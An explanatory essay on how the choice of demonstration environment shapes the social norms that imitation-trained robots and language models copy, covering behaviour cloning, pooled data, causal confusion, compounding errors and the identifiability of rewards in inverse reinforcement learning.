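# How the choice of demonstration environment shapes the values of imitation-trained agents

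## What imitation-trained agents copy and who chooses it

Imitation learning trains a machine to act by giving it recorded behaviour to reproduce. Engineers use it for self-driving cars and for robots that move among pedestrians, and the first stage of training a language model is also a form of it. The recordings come from particular people in particular places, so the machine copies those people's habits, such as keeping to one side of a corridor, along with the skill the engineers wanted.

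A robotic wheelchair named Vulcan learned to keep right, as Americans tend to do, by observing pedestrians. In *Socially-Aware Navigation Using Topological Maps and Social Norm Learning*, Johnson and Kuipers (2018) had it drive around University of Michigan buildings and use lasers to track the people it met. The software recorded each person's position between the left wall (0) and the right wall (1) and turned the counts into a probability distribution. The motion planner then penalized positions where people seldom walked. Over some 90 minutes of driving, Vulcan's average position was 0.66, compared with 0.48 over a similar period without the learned norm. It passed oncoming pedestrians on the conventional side in 88.5% of 61 encounters, up from 59.5% of 42. The pedestrians, who did not know about the experiment, also moved 15 to 20 centimetres further right.

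If Vulcan were moved from Michigan to Osaka, it would probably keep right among pedestrians who keep left. Zanlungo, Ikeda and Kanda (2012), in *A Microscopic “Social Norm” Model to Obtain Realistic Macroscopic Velocity and Density*, tracked pedestrians in an underground passage in the city's Umeda district and found that people kept left in all three corridors they measured. Johnson and Kuipers never tried such a move, but they deliberately left the particular building out of the learned distribution so that a habit observed in one corridor would apply in every corridor. This lets the robot learn from a practical amount of data, but it would also carry the Michigan habit to Japan. A new round of counting in Osaka would correct the habit, if someone knew it was needed.

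The harm might be small. In the hallway experiment of *Intent Representation and Human Distraction Modulate the Effects of Legible Robot Motion* (2026), 69% of encounters between a person and a robot resolved to the same side, so there was clearly a convention. Yet a robot that picked its side at random and signalled it early coordinated better than robots that gave no such signal, even though encounters with the non-signalling robots followed the convention far more often. Passing sides are a useful example because they are easy to see and count, but the same mechanism applies to habits that matter more.

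### Showing a norm and writing one down

A demonstration is an example of behaviour that engineers train an agent to reproduce, such as a recording of someone walking down a corridor. The person walking is the demonstrator, and the place, people, time and circumstances of the recording make up the demonstration environment. Training produces a policy, a learned rule that maps what the agent observes to what it does.

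The two standard ways to turn demonstrations into a policy are behaviour cloning and inverse reinforcement learning. *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (Gammelli, Lorenzetti and colleagues, 2026) explains the difference with a robot that has to cross a city quickly, given some example routes from an expert. In behaviour cloning, engineers pair each situation with the expert's action, such as a right turn at a particular junction, and fit a model to predict those actions. The resulting policy is weak at junctions the expert never visited. Inverse reinforcement learning infers the reward function that the expert seems to pursue, perhaps a preference for roads with high speed limits and few stop signs, and then trains a policy to pursue it on any street. Vulcan's method is simpler than either, but it resembles inverse reinforcement learning in that the habit became a cost term in a planner, which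 applies it wherever the robot goes.

Instead of having an agent imitate, designers can write the reward themselves and let the agent learn by trial and error what earns the most of it. Chen, Everett and colleagues (2017), in *Socially Aware Motion Planning with Deep Reinforcement Learning*, did this for the same norm that Vulcan learned by watching. Their simulated agents earned reward for reaching a goal and lost it for colliding. They also lost reward whenever another agent was in a penalised region, which in a head-on meeting was a patch ahead and to the right. Agents trained this way passed on the right. When the team changed the regions and retrained from the same starting network, the agents passed on the left. The penalties that determine the side are readable in the code, and adapting the agents to Osaka would mean editing a few lines and retraining.

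Most social behaviour is harder to specify. Johnson and Kuipers argue that norms are so loosely defined, and so dependent on culture, that learning them from observation has worked best. Marpally, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *ACME*, a dataset of robots driving among pedestrians, write that rules such as how close is too close, or how to yield in a tight space, are "rarely explicitly documented". Circumstances can also override such rules. *Principles and Guidelines for Evaluating Social Robot Navigation Algorithms* (2023) describes a hospital robot bringing an emergency drug to a doctor, for which politeness matters less than arriving. A reward also leaves out whatever its author did not think of. In a simulated game between pedestrians and vehicles, *Learning social norms enhances compatibility in dynamic human-AI coordination* (2026) found that agents rewarded only for the task did not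 develop the coordination that people show, but agents also rewarded for coordination, such as for being predictable, did.

There is also a practical reason. *Ratatouille* (Han, Vanniasinghe and colleagues, 2025), a University of Toronto project on social navigation, points out that trial and error among real pedestrians means real collisions.

Chen and colleagues disagree about the difficulty. They concede that specifying what a robot should do among people is hard, but hold that specifying what it should not do is easy, and that a rough penalty is enough. Their results support this for passing, overtaking and crossing. But a penalty can only cover a norm that somebody has noticed and named, whereas a policy trained on demonstrations "implicitly captures" the expert's social norms, as Han and colleagues write. This saves a great deal of work, but it also allows a policy to be trained without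 anyone knowing which norms it has copied.

### Text as a record of its writers

Pretraining a language model works much like imitation learning from demonstrations, even though people who write forum posts, for example, aren't trying to demonstrate anything to a machine. The model receives the beginning of a document and predicts the next token, which is a word or piece of a word. The text so far is the observation, the next token is the action, and the writer is the demonstrator. *Principles and Practice of Deep Representation Learning* (2026) describes the aim as getting the model to output human-like text. *Provable Long-Range Benefits of Next-Token Prediction* (2025) formalizes this with two probability distributions, one that generates the training documents and one that belongs to the model. Training moves the model's distribution towards the one that generates the documents, so a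 different set of documents gives the model a different target.

Predicting text well requires some understanding of the people behind it. In *The Persona Selection Model*, Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026) gave a pretrained Claude model the start of a story in which Linda asks her former colleague David to recommend her for a job, unaware that he wants it too. In the model's continuation, David protects his own ambitions and writes a lukewarm reference. To produce this, the model needed some representation of what each character wants and of what people in similar stories tend to do.

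A pretraining corpus, the text used at this stage, differs from a Michigan corridor in that its writers disagree with one another. Pretraining therefore gives a model many habits, and the text it is continuing determines which appears. The selection of documents affects how common each habit is and which are missing.

Post-training turns this predictor into an assistant, relying less on imitation and more on something like a reward. Marks and colleagues, who work at the AI company Anthropic, describe how developers use dialogues to reinforce helpful, accurate and thoughtful answers and make inaccurate or harmful ones less likely. The preferred answer need not resemble anything a person once wrote. However, *Learning Representations through Token Prediction* (2026) describes a widely used method that maximises a reward while penalising the model for moving away from its pretrained version,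 so the model tends to keep the habits it copied. Marks and colleagues propose that post-training mainly refines one of the many characters the model learned in pretraining, though they are unsure how complete this account is. Anthropic, which calls the account the *persona selection model*, also leaves open whether longer post-training will make it less accurate.

### Four decisions about what to record

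*A Survey on Human-aware Robot Navigation* (Möller, Furnari and colleagues, 2021) points out that in ordinary "passive" learning, the researcher alone chooses the input. Choosing the environment means deciding, at least, where to record, whom to record, on what occasions, and which recordings to throw away.

The ACME project had to make all of these choices, and its team describes them unusually openly. The team recorded pedestrians at eight sites in five countries, partly because people keep right in the United States, Spain and Germany and left in Singapore and Japan. Seven of the sites are university campuses and the other is a science museum. A policy trained on the whole set therefore learns from both walking conventions, but from very few pedestrians outside universities and museums.

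The demonstrators are the robots' operators, who followed common guidelines. They chose a destination before setting off and, where the hardware allowed, stayed far enough away for the robot to look autonomous. Operators of robots with speech could use three phrases, "Excuse Me", "Attention, Robot Here" and "Please Give Way", so a robot that copies them can ask people to move but has no words for thanking them. The teams chose hours when the robot would meet the most people. Operators pressed "Discard" when the hardware malfunctioned or when a passer-by came up to them to talk, which is sensible but leaves the data with few examples of a curious stranger interrupting the job.

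The demonstrator need not be a person. Gammelli and colleagues list "Who is the expert?" among the basic design questions and mention existing control software as one possible answer. In the Toronto project, a conventional controller steered the robot along its path by default, and a human operator took over when necessary. The robot was just following that controller in 73% of the resulting demonstrations. Han and colleagues collected 11 hours of data on a campus and favoured the minutes between classes, when the walkways were full and students were presumably in the greatest hurry.

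Discarding demonstrations can reintroduce a written reward. One technique that Gammelli and colleagues describe ranks the demonstrations by a score and trains only on the top few per cent. If the score counts speed, the technique discards the patient demonstrators' examples first.

Developers of cars and text corpora face the same decisions. The entries below are invented illustrations.

| Decision | Self-driving car | Text corpus |
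|---|---|---|
| Place | Record on wide suburban roads near the depot | Collect pages from the English-language web |
| People | Hire professional drivers and tell them to obey every speed limit | Give encyclopaedia writers more weight than forum users |
| Occasion | Drive on dry weekdays | Stop collecting at a fixed date |
| Discards | Delete drives with hard braking | Drop pages that contain words on a blocklist |

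Every entry has an ordinary engineering reason. Deleting hard braking removes clumsy driving, but it would also remove the times a driver braked hard for someone who had stepped into the road. A blocklist meant for pornography could also remove sexual-health advice. Often the reason is just that the recordings already exist. Möller and colleagues mention a navigation agent whose developers trained it on real-estate videos from YouTube, which presumably show tidy homes with nobody in the way.

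### Encoded values, missing skills and written rules

Here, an encoded value is a consistent priority in an agent's behaviour between options that could each be defended. The term implies nothing about inner motives, and an observer can establish such a value from behaviour alone. *Metrics for Evaluating Social Conformity of Crowd Navigation Algorithms* (2022) measures side preference this way by running a robot through fixed scenarios of passing, overtaking and crossing, labelling each run "left" or "right", and reporting the percentages. Vulcan's tendency to keep right fits this definition well. It left about half a metre between itself and oncoming pedestrians with or without the learned norm, so neither side was safer, but the norm changed how consistently it chose a side.

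Lacking a skill is different from having a preference that doesn't suit the setting. In Osaka, Vulcan would probably drive competently but on the wrong side of the corridor. A robot whose recordings contained no revolving doors might jam in one because it had never learned to use them. *Physical AI* (2026) explains that a cloned policy can imitate its demonstrations accurately and still fail in use, because success depends on whether they cover the situations it meets. A rough check for a preference is to repeat a situation in which the agent can manage either option and see whether it keeps choosing the same one.

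The check does not always show whether a behavior came from the demonstrators or the environment. If a car never lets pedestrians cross at side streets, its demonstrators may have driven past waiting pedestrians, or the recordings may contain no waiting pedestrians at all. The car would behave the same way in both cases, but the first calls for recording different drivers, and the second for recording on streets where pedestrians wait to cross.

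Behaviour alone also cannot distinguish an encoded value from a written rule. Vulcan and the agents of Chen and colleagues both keep right, and only the history of each system shows that Vulcan's habit came from Michigan pedestrians and the agents' habit from a penalty term. Even finding the number in a file may not be enough, because engineers have long expressed norms as weighted terms in a navigation cost, and as *SoGuDiff* (2026) notes, they may set the weights by hand or recover them from demonstrations. A preference can also arise without being written or copied. Before Chen and colleagues added their penalty, their agents had already developed a preference for passing on the right in symmetrical encounters. It depended largely on the network's starting values and on randomly generated training cases, and it switched to the left when the two agents differed in size and speed. A consistent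 side is therefore weak evidence of imitation unless changing the demonstrations also changes the side.

Choosing an environment sets a norm silently when the people responsible choose it for convenience or do not record the choice as one about norms, even if the choice is public. ACME's choice of countries was not silent, because its team explains that it chose them for the side on which people walk. The choice of campuses, where most of the teams work, comes closer to being silent.

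The Toronto project provides a clearer example, and it is fully documented. Han and colleagues doubled their data by mirroring each recording left to right, including the path, the people and the steering. A clip of the operator passing to the left of a standing person thus produced a second clip of the robot passing on the right. They present this as an easy way to add variety, and it improved performance considerably. But mirroring also removed any passing convention contained in the 11 hours of driving. If the operator had kept right around other people, the mirrored half would keep left exactly as often, so the policy that best fits the data would treat the two sides alike.

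## How recorded surroundings enter a copied policy

Mirroring the Toronto recordings made the best-fitting policy treat left and right alike. Similar arithmetic applies whenever demonstrations disagree, and it follows from how behaviour cloning scores a policy. Datres, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Multimodality in Generative Behavioral Cloning*, write the score, or loss, as an expectation:

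L(π) = 𝔼[ −log π(a | s) ]

Here s is a situation as the robot's sensors register it, a is what the demonstrator did next, and π(a | s) is the probability the policy gives that action. 𝔼 is the average over all recorded pairs of situation and action. The loss is low when the policy gives high probability to what the demonstrators did. A situation that makes up a tenth of the recordings contributes a tenth of the terms in the average, and one that never occurred contributes none. The demonstration environment therefore affects both which actions the policy copies and how much each situation counts toward the loss.

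Suppose that in one kind of head-on meeting, a share r of the demonstrators passed on the right. If the policy passes on the right with probability p, the loss for that situation is −r log p − (1 − r) log(1 − p), which is smallest when p equals r. With enough data and a flexible enough network, the policy therefore reproduces the frequencies in the recordings.

### Pooling two places

Now suppose that engineers pool recordings from several places, and that a head-on meeting looks the same in all of them. Place k supplies a fraction wₖ of the data. The situation s makes up a fraction dₖ(s) of that place's recordings, and people there take action a with probability πₖ(a | s). The policy with the lowest loss is then

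π\*(a | s) = Σₖ wₖ dₖ(s) πₖ(a | s) ÷ Σₖ wₖ dₖ(s)

In a given situation, the copied policy is an average of the local policies, weighted by each place's share of the recorded examples of that situation. Weihs, Jain and colleagues (2020) prove a general version in *Bridging the Imitation Gap by Adaptive Insubordination*. When demonstrators know something that the learner cannot observe, such as the place in this example, the best imitator averages their behaviour over all the cases that look alike to it.

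Suppose 90% of the data comes from place A, where people pass right 95% of the time, and 10% comes from place B, where people pass right 20% of the time. If head-on meetings are equally common in both sets of recordings, the pooled policy passes right in 0.9 × 0.95 + 0.1 × 0.20 = 87.5% of meetings. A robot and a pedestrian clash when one moves to their own right and the other to their own left, because both then head for the same side of the corridor. If they choose independently, they clash in 0.875 × 0.80 + 0.125 × 0.20 = 72.5% of meetings in B. A robot trained only in B would clash in 32% of meetings there, because people in B don't all pass on the same side.

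| Training data | Robot passes right | Clashes in A | Clashes in B |
|---|---|---|---|
| A only | 95% | 9.5% | 77% |
| 90% A, 10% B | 87.5% | 16.3% | 72.5% |
| Half A, half B | 57.5% | 43.3% | 54.5% |
| B only | 20% | 77% | 32% |

Adding B's recordings to A's reduces clashes in B only from 77% to 72.5%. An even split makes the robot unreliable in both places. If the 90/10 robot always took its most probable action, it would pass on the right every time and clash in 80% of meetings in B. Real pedestrians watch the robot and adjust, so the true clash rates would probably be lower.

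The weights depend on the situation, so a place's share of the total hours can mislead. If B has narrow corridors and head-on meetings are nine times as common in its recordings as in the rest, B supplies half of all such meetings with only 10% of the data. The policy then passes right 57.5% of the time. Another hundred hours recorded in B's empty corridors would not change how often the policy passes right.

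Weihs and colleagues illustrate a further problem with an agent in the middle of a line whose goal is at one end. The teacher knows which end, but the agent can see only a few steps ahead. The best imitator steps left or right at random until an end comes into view. Walking to one end to look would be better, but the teacher never has to do that, so the agent has no example of it to copy. Likewise, people who live in B already know which side to take, so recordings of them will contain few examples of someone watching other people first, as a sensible visitor would.

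### Averaging a swerve

Robots often output a number, such as how far to move sideways, rather than choose between "left" and "right". Training commonly penalises the squared difference between the policy's number and the demonstrator's. The best single prediction is then the mean of the recorded actions, as *Primary-Fine Decoupling for Action Generation in Robotic Imitation* (2026) explains.

If people swerve 0.6 m to one side or the other, and A and B supply the same number of meetings, then 57.5% of the swerves go right and 42.5% go left. The mean swerve is 0.575 × 0.6 − 0.425 × 0.6 = 0.09 m to the right. The robot therefore walks almost straight at the person, which no demonstrator in either place did.

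Datres and colleagues tested this kind of averaging in four simulated navigation tasks, each with several valid routes. The policy that predicted a single path took the invalid average in all four and never succeeded. A similar policy failed every time on a real surgical robot that had two valid ways to grasp a piece of tissue.

Engineers can avoid the averaging by letting the network represent several options at once. *Behavior Transformers* (2022) models the demonstrator's actions as a mixture of separate clusters. But such a network can still lose the less common habit during training. Datres and colleagues calculate that the default setting of ACT, a popular method, is likely to leave only one option. In their tissue experiment, one policy that had collapsed to a single grasp still succeeded 85% of the time, so an engineer who looked only at success rates could miss that a local habit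 had disappeared.

### Cues to the location

If the robot can see something that identifies the place, such as the language on the signs, meetings in A and B no longer look alike. For a situation that occurs only in B, the formula gives A no weight and returns B's own policy. Ortega, Kunesch and colleagues (2021) note in *Shaking the foundations* that observations are often rich enough to identify the task.

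The cue has to be present when the robot is in use and reliable enough to overcome the imbalance in the data. Suppose one style of sign is visible in 90% of the meetings in B and 10% of those in A. Because A has nine times as much data, half of the recorded meetings with the sign come from A, and a robot that sees the sign will still pass right 57.5% of the time.

The network must also connect the cue to the right behaviour. In *Shortcut Learning in Generalist Robot Policies*, Xing, Luo and colleagues (2025) studied policies trained on a large collection of robot datasets from different laboratories. In simulation, they told three such policies to put a spoon on a towel, a task from one dataset. All three consistently went to pick up a Coke can, a task found only in another. They also reproduced the problem with a real robot arm by recording one task from one camera position and a second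 task from another. When they gave the instruction for the second task with the camera in the first position, the policy performed the first task.

So a cue that would help a robot choose the correct side in B could also make it ignore its instructions there. The loss does not distinguish a local habit from a task that someone happened to record there. Xing and colleagues largely fixed the problem by adding a third task, recorded from both camera positions, which raised success on the unfamiliar combinations from 20% to 75%. More variety alone did not help. In a simulated test with ten camera positions, each tied to its own task, success fell to zero. A project that adds countries to its dataset should therefore record some of the same tasks in all of them, preferably with the same robot.

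If a policy can't observe which place it is in, giving it its own past actions as input can make matters worse. In the recordings, passing right is good evidence of being in A, because local people chose the side. The robot's own choice is not evidence of where it is, but a policy that continues the sequence as if a demonstrator had produced it will treat that choice as evidence. After the pooled robot passes right once, the implied probability of being in A rises from 90% to 98%, leaving aside how the pedestrian moved. The robot's chance of passing right next time rises from 87.5% to 93%, even if it is in B. Ortega and colleagues call this *self-delusion*. They show that the correct calculation doesn't count the agent's own actions as evidence about the place and uses only what happens afterwards, such as which way the pedestrian steps.

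### Situations nobody recorded

The loss depends only on the recorded situations, so two policies that agree in all of them get the same loss, however much they differ elsewhere. In unrecorded situations, the robot's behaviour depends on how its network generalises, which depends on the network's design, initial weights and training procedure.

*Demystifying Diffusion Policies* (He, Liu and colleagues, 2025) examined this with a robot that had learned to grasp a cup from 30 demonstrations. Its policy was a common type that refines random noise into a movement. When the team put the cup between two recorded positions, the robot closely repeated one of the nearby recorded movements instead of blending them. It even produced a recorded movement when shown a picture of a cat or a dog, and unfamiliar images tended to trigger the same one or two movements. The team thinks much larger datasets may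 lead to real generalisation.

If navigation policies behave similarly, a robot in an unfamiliar place would apply the habit from whichever recording its network treats as most similar, rather than staying neutral about local norms. That similarity might have nothing to do with how people there walk.

### Causal confusion

A policy can also predict the demonstrators' actions well from a cue that did not cause them. *Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning* (de Haan, Jayaraman and Levine, 2019) gives the example of a car whose camera sees both the road and a dashboard light that comes on whenever the driver brakes. A network can predict braking accurately from the light, but when the network drives, the light stays off until it brakes, so it fails to stop for a pedestrian. A network trained with the dashboard covered learns to respond to the pedestrian.

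The problem is hard to notice because the confused policy can do better on recorded data. De Haan and colleagues cite an experiment in the video game Grand Theft Auto V, where Wang and colleagues compared driving policies with and without information about the car's past path. The policy with this information predicted held-out demonstrations better, but when it drove, it covered 46% less distance and had almost twice as many collisions.

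A policy can fail to copy a value that every demonstrator had. Suppose the drivers in a dataset always stop for pedestrians, but all the recorded pedestrians use painted crossings. The policy may learn to stop for the paint. In a town where people cross wherever they like, the car would then often fail to stop, and would seem to place little value on pedestrians' safety.

De Haan and colleagues address the confusion by training a network that can use any subset of its inputs. To find the subset that works, they either ask the expert what to do in situations where policies using different subsets would act differently, or run the policies and measure the reward. Running the policies worked better in their tests, but it requires a reward. For a social norm, someone would have to specify the norm as a reward, which imitation was meant to make unnecessary. *Deploying Embodied Model with Online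 Residual Imitation* (2026) still describes causal confusion as "a standing hazard of imitation learning", and notes that each known case has needed either its own fix or expensive further questioning of the expert.

### Compounding errors

The training loss measures errors in situations the demonstrators encountered, but a robot in use encounters situations that its own actions create. This difference between training and use is a form of distribution shift. Ross and Bagnell (2010) showed in *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning* that the resulting total error can grow with the square of the task's length.

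Suppose a policy has a probability ε of making a mistake at each step in familiar situations, and the task takes T steps. If mistakes had no further consequences, the expected number of mistakes would be Tε. But an early mistake can lead to an unfamiliar situation in which every later step goes wrong, so in the worst case the expected number grows as T²ε. With an error rate of 0.1% and 100 steps, Tε is 0.1 mistakes and T²ε is 10.

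*A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* (Ross, Gordon and Bagnell, 2010) proposed a remedy called DAgger, short for *dataset aggregation*. Engineers train a policy on ordinary demonstrations and run it. They then ask the expert for the correct action in each situation the policy reached, add the answers to the dataset, and train again. After several rounds, the data include the situations that the policy's own mistakes produce.

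DAgger was tested in two video games. In a kart-racing game, more laps by the human expert did not reduce how often the trained kart fell off the track, because the laps were all similar and included little about how to recover. With DAgger, the kart stopped falling off after 15 rounds of one lap each. In Super Mario Bros., the expert always jumped well before reaching an obstacle. The ordinary imitator often got stuck against obstacles because it had no examples of what to do once it was touching one, which DAgger provided.

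According to *Action Chunking and Exploratory Data Collection Yield Exponential Improvements in Behavior Cloning* (2025), errors are often less harmful when actions are discrete, and a suitable loss can remove their dependence on task length. For continuous movements, errors can grow exponentially, and changing the learning procedure alone cannot prevent this in the worst case. *Why Does Action Chunking Improve Behavioral Cloning Performance in Robotic Control?* (2026) proves that predicting actions from earlier observations can reduce this growth. *Revisiting Open-Loop Execution in Robotics* (2026) describes DAgger as still a standard method.

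Compounding errors matter for norms because a wrong first step leads to social situations that the demonstrators rarely faced. A robot from A that keeps right in B will often end up face to face with a pedestrian, and A's recordings contain few such standoffs. DAgger could fill the gap, but engineers who choose the experts for these corrections are again choosing whose norms to copy. If they ask operators from A how to resolve a standoff in B, the new data will contain A's norms.

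### The same weighting in text

The formula for pooled data also applies to language models, where s is the text so far, a is the next token, and sources of text replace A and B. The weight wₖ is the share of training text from source k after developers have repeated or removed documents.

In a hypothetical corpus, Americans wrote 90% of the pages about family life, and Spaniards writing in English wrote the other 10%. After the words "Most families eat dinner at", the best prediction gives most of the probability to American dinner times, because both groups write such sentences and the Americans write more of them. If the sentence begins "In Seville", the best prediction depends mostly on the writers who mention Seville, some of whom may be American tourists.

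A longer prompt usually gives more evidence about the source. Higuchi, Nishikawa and colleagues (2025), in *When Does Metadata Conditioning (NOT) Work for Language Model Pre-Training?*, studied this with artificial languages built from many combinations of grammatical rules. They trained some models with labels identifying the rules behind each text and others without, then tested all of them without labels. Given only five tokens, models trained without labels completed 81% of the texts grammatically, while those trained with full labels completed none. With 25 tokens, the two groups performed about equally well. The models trained with labels had apparently come to depend on them and could not infer the rules from a short prompt.

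Labels can also be useful, because they let a user choose which source's habits appear. In *Metadata Conditioning Accelerates Language Model Pre-training* (2025), Gao, Wettig and colleagues placed each document's web address before its text for the first 90% of training and left it out for the rest. One of the resulting models answered 60.9% of questions on a common-sense test correctly when the prompt began with the address of a trivia site, and 53.6% when it began with the address of the forum 4chan. Starting the prompt with Wikipedia's address made the model's writing less toxic.

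Experiments with contradictory facts partly support the weighting. *Where Knowledge Collides* (2026) continued training language models on facts with two conflicting answers. GPT-2 XL gave the two answers average probabilities of 0.43 and 0.41, close to what the formula predicts if both were equally common. *Blind Men and the Elephant* (2026) compared how often web documents supported each of two verified accounts of the same matter. Models were more likely to recall both accounts when more documents supported the less common one. This is only a correlation, and the web sample was a substitute for the training data, which developers generally do not disclose.

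Consistency can matter as well as frequency. *Truth as a Compression Artifact in Language Model Training* (2026) notes that models trained on contradictory answers tend to prefer the correct one, and suggests that this is because answers that follow a rule are easier to predict, and so to learn, than unsystematic errors. By the same reasoning, consistent false answers would not be at a disadvantage. Norms are usually consistent. "Keep left" is as simple a rule as "keep right", so this tendency probably wouldn't protect a minority norm from a more common one, or correct a bad norm that most of the writers share.

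### How large the effects are

We cannot work out from theory how large any of these effects are in real systems. The clash rates in the example depend on invented percentages and on the assumption that meetings in A and B look identical to the robot. To calculate the rates for a real robot, engineers would need to know how often each situation appears in the recordings from each place, which cues the robot's network uses, and how pedestrians respond. For a language model, they would also need to know how much post-training changes the habits it copied.

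Conflict between demonstrators may be rare. Datres and colleagues estimated how many distinct options demonstrators took in similar situations in several standard simulated benchmarks. The averages ranged from about 1.0 to 1.2, and policies that simply predicted the mean remained competitive. Their tissue-grasping data, which they designed to contain two options, gave an estimate of 2.3 over the longer of two time spans. They leave open whether large collections of real robot recordings are more like the benchmarks or the tissue task.

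## Why behaviour in one setting leaves preferences undetermined

Inverse reinforcement learning infers what people want from recordings of their behaviour. If the inference were correct, a robot could use it to pursue what people want in any building, including in situations that were not recorded. But the recordings usually fit many different preferences, and which ones they rule out depends on where the recordings were made.

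### What a corridor can reveal

Suppose a pedestrian meets someone coming the other way and can either wait for them to pass or squeeze by, intruding on their personal space. The pedestrian tries to keep this cost low:

cost = t + w × d

Here t is the waiting time in seconds, d is the intrusion in metres, and w is the weight the pedestrian gives to personal space, in seconds per metre. The reward is the negative of the whole expression. Engineers need to find w if they want a robot to give personal space the same weight as the pedestrian does.

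In a wide corridor, the pedestrian walks past without waiting or intruding. The penalty is zero for any weight w, so a thousand hours of such recordings fit w = 0.1 as well as w = 1,000.

A narrow corridor reveals more about w. If the pedestrian waits 4 seconds to avoid intruding by 0.5 m, then 4 is less than 0.5w, so w is above 8. If the same pedestrian refuses to wait 10 seconds to avoid the same intrusion, w is below 20. In each layout, the pedestrian's choice shows only whether w is above or below the wait divided by the intrusion, and the building determines which ratios occur.

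Weights of 9 and 19 both fit these two observations, but they produce different behaviour at a hospital doorway where a 6-second wait would avoid a 0.5 m intrusion. The robot with a weight of 9 squeezes past, while the robot with a weight of 19 waits.

### How many rewards fit one environment

Ng and Russell (2000) showed in *Algorithms for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* that many different rewards can make the same behaviour optimal, so even an observer who knows a person's entire policy can't tell from the policy alone which reward the person is pursuing. A reward that is equal everywhere is always one of the candidates, because it makes every action as good as any other.

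Amin and Singh (2016), in *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, restate Ng and Russell's exact condition. A policy π is optimal for a reward R if, for every action a,

(P_π − P_a)(I − γP_π)⁻¹R ≥ 0

R lists the reward of each state. P_π and P_a contain the probabilities of moving between states when the person follows the policy or takes action a. I is the identity matrix, and γ, a number below 1, makes later rewards count for less. The term (I − γP_π)⁻¹R is the total reward the person can expect from each state onwards. The inequality therefore requires the person's usual action to lead, on average, to states at least as good as those action a leads to. Both P matrices describe the environment, so moving a wall changes which rewards satisfy the inequality.

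Ng and Russell suggested choosing the reward under which the observed policy beats the alternatives by the widest margin. In the corridor with the 4-second wait, waiting beats intruding by 0.5w − 4. This margin grows with the weight w, so the rule selects the largest weight the engineers allow, and a robot that learned from one pedestrian's 4-second wait may stand aside for minutes. The standard version also subtracts a penalty for large rewards. A large enough penalty lowers the chosen weight to 8, the bottom of the range, so the robot's politeness depends on a technical setting, the size of the penalty.

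Some of the ambiguity is harmless. Ng, Harada and Russell (1999) proved in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations* that adding a certain kind of bonus never changes the optimal policy. The bonus for moving from state s to state s′ is

γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

where Φ, the *potential*, can be any function of the state. Leaving discounting aside, suppose a pedestrian gains 5 points on entering a lobby and loses 5 on leaving it. Every route through the lobby gains nothing overall, so the bonus gives the pedestrian no reason to change route, and nobody could detect it by watching. With discounting, the bonuses along a route still add up to an amount that depends only on where the route starts. This holds in every building. Apart from rescaling, it is also the only change to a reward that is safe without further assumptions about the environment.

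The rewards that fit one policy in one environment form a larger set, and Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021), in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, describe all of it. They model a person who usually takes better actions but sometimes takes worse ones, with a number λ for how random the choices are. For any function v of the state, the following reward explains the person's policy perfectly:

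f(s, a) = λ log π(a | s) + v(s) − γ Σ T(s′ | s, a) v(s′)

T(s′ | s, a) is the probability that action a leads from s to s′, and the sum runs over all possible next states. v(s) is how much the person values being in state s, counting everything that follows from it. Behaviour does not reveal v, so in a building with 50 states, 50 numbers are left undetermined.

Setting v to zero recovers behaviour cloning. The reward becomes λ log π(a | s), as if the demonstrator liked each action for its own sake and didn't care where it led. A robot with this reward would repeat the recorded action probabilities in any building with the same states and actions, even if a step to the right now led down a staircase. Cao and colleagues point out that many inverse reinforcement learning methods implicitly assume that the demonstrator is short-sighted in this way.

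### Learning from several environments

*Repeated Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2017) notes that most early work inferred a reward from a single fixed environment. Amin and Singh argue that much of the ambiguity about the reward comes from using only one environment. Doubling every reward, or adding 5 to each, changes no decision in any environment, so they treat these differences as a choice of units. They call the remaining ambiguity *experimental unidentifiability*, which arises when the person never had to choose between two things in the observed environment but might have to in another.

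In one example, an agent on a grid always takes the shortest path to square x. This behaviour doesn't show whether only x is rewarding or whether square y, which lies on the way, is rewarding too. New walls can separate the two squares. If the agent then settles for y when x is at least 11 steps away and y at most 4, the observer learns that y is rewarding and roughly how its reward compares with that of x.

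An experimenter who can change the environment freely needs few environments to learn an agent's preferences. Amin and Singh first have the agent choose between pairs of states, many pairs at once, and keep the winners, as in a knockout tournament. This finds the most rewarding state, and a second tournament finds the least rewarding. For each remaining state, the agent then chooses between staying there and a gamble between the best and worst states. The odds at which the agent switches show where the state's reward falls between those two. For 100 states and a precision of 1%, about 21 environments are enough.

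The proof assumes that the agent always acts optimally, that its reward depends only on the state, and that the observer learns what it would do in every state. The experimenter must also be able to make any action lead anywhere. Amin and Singh call this unrealistic, so they also simulated an experimenter who could only put up walls on a 10-by-10 grid, where one square was worth 10, five were worth 1 and the rest nothing. With a single maze, even the best of many attempts misjudged the value of some square by more than 5. After 25 mazes, each chosen to rule out as many remaining rewards as possible, the largest error averaged 0.27. With randomly generated mazes, the largest error was 0.97 at best.

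Cao and colleagues need only two environments, but they assume the observer knows more. The observer must know λ, how heavily the person discounts the future, how each environment responds to actions, and exactly how often the person takes each action. The two environments must differ enough in what the actions lead to, and the reward must be the same in both. Then at most one reward fits, up to an added constant. If the environments are nearly alike, small errors in the estimated policies can cause large errors in the inferred reward.

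For social norms, the assumption that the reward stays the same is doubtful. Pedestrians in Michigan and Osaka use different buildings and also prefer different sides, so there may be no common reward that fits both. Finding that none fits would be useful, because it would mean that the people differ or the model is wrong. But real recordings are noisy, and a best-fit algorithm will return a compromise, much as behaviour cloning does with pooled data. The reward can also change within a single building, since students who are late for a lecture may refuse a wait that they would accept an hour later. Engineers should therefore estimate w by recording the same people in several layouts, under similar time pressure. They need similar layouts in two cities to find out whether w differs between them.

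Kleine Buening, Villin and Dimitrakakis (2022), in *Environment Design for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, let the algorithm choose where the expert gives the next demonstration. After each demonstration, the algorithm estimates which reward functions could explain the expert's behaviour so far. It then picks the environment where acting on that estimate would lose the most reward, on average, compared with acting on the true reward function.

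In the corridor example, suppose w is equally likely to be anywhere between 8 and 20 and the intrusion is always 0.5 m. The method would select a layout with a 7-second wait. Whether the robot waits or intrudes there, its cost is on average 0.75 seconds higher than if it knew w. With any other wait, this gap would be smaller if the robot took the option with the lower average cost. In a wide corridor, knowing w would not lower the robot's cost, so the method would not select one for recording demonstrations.

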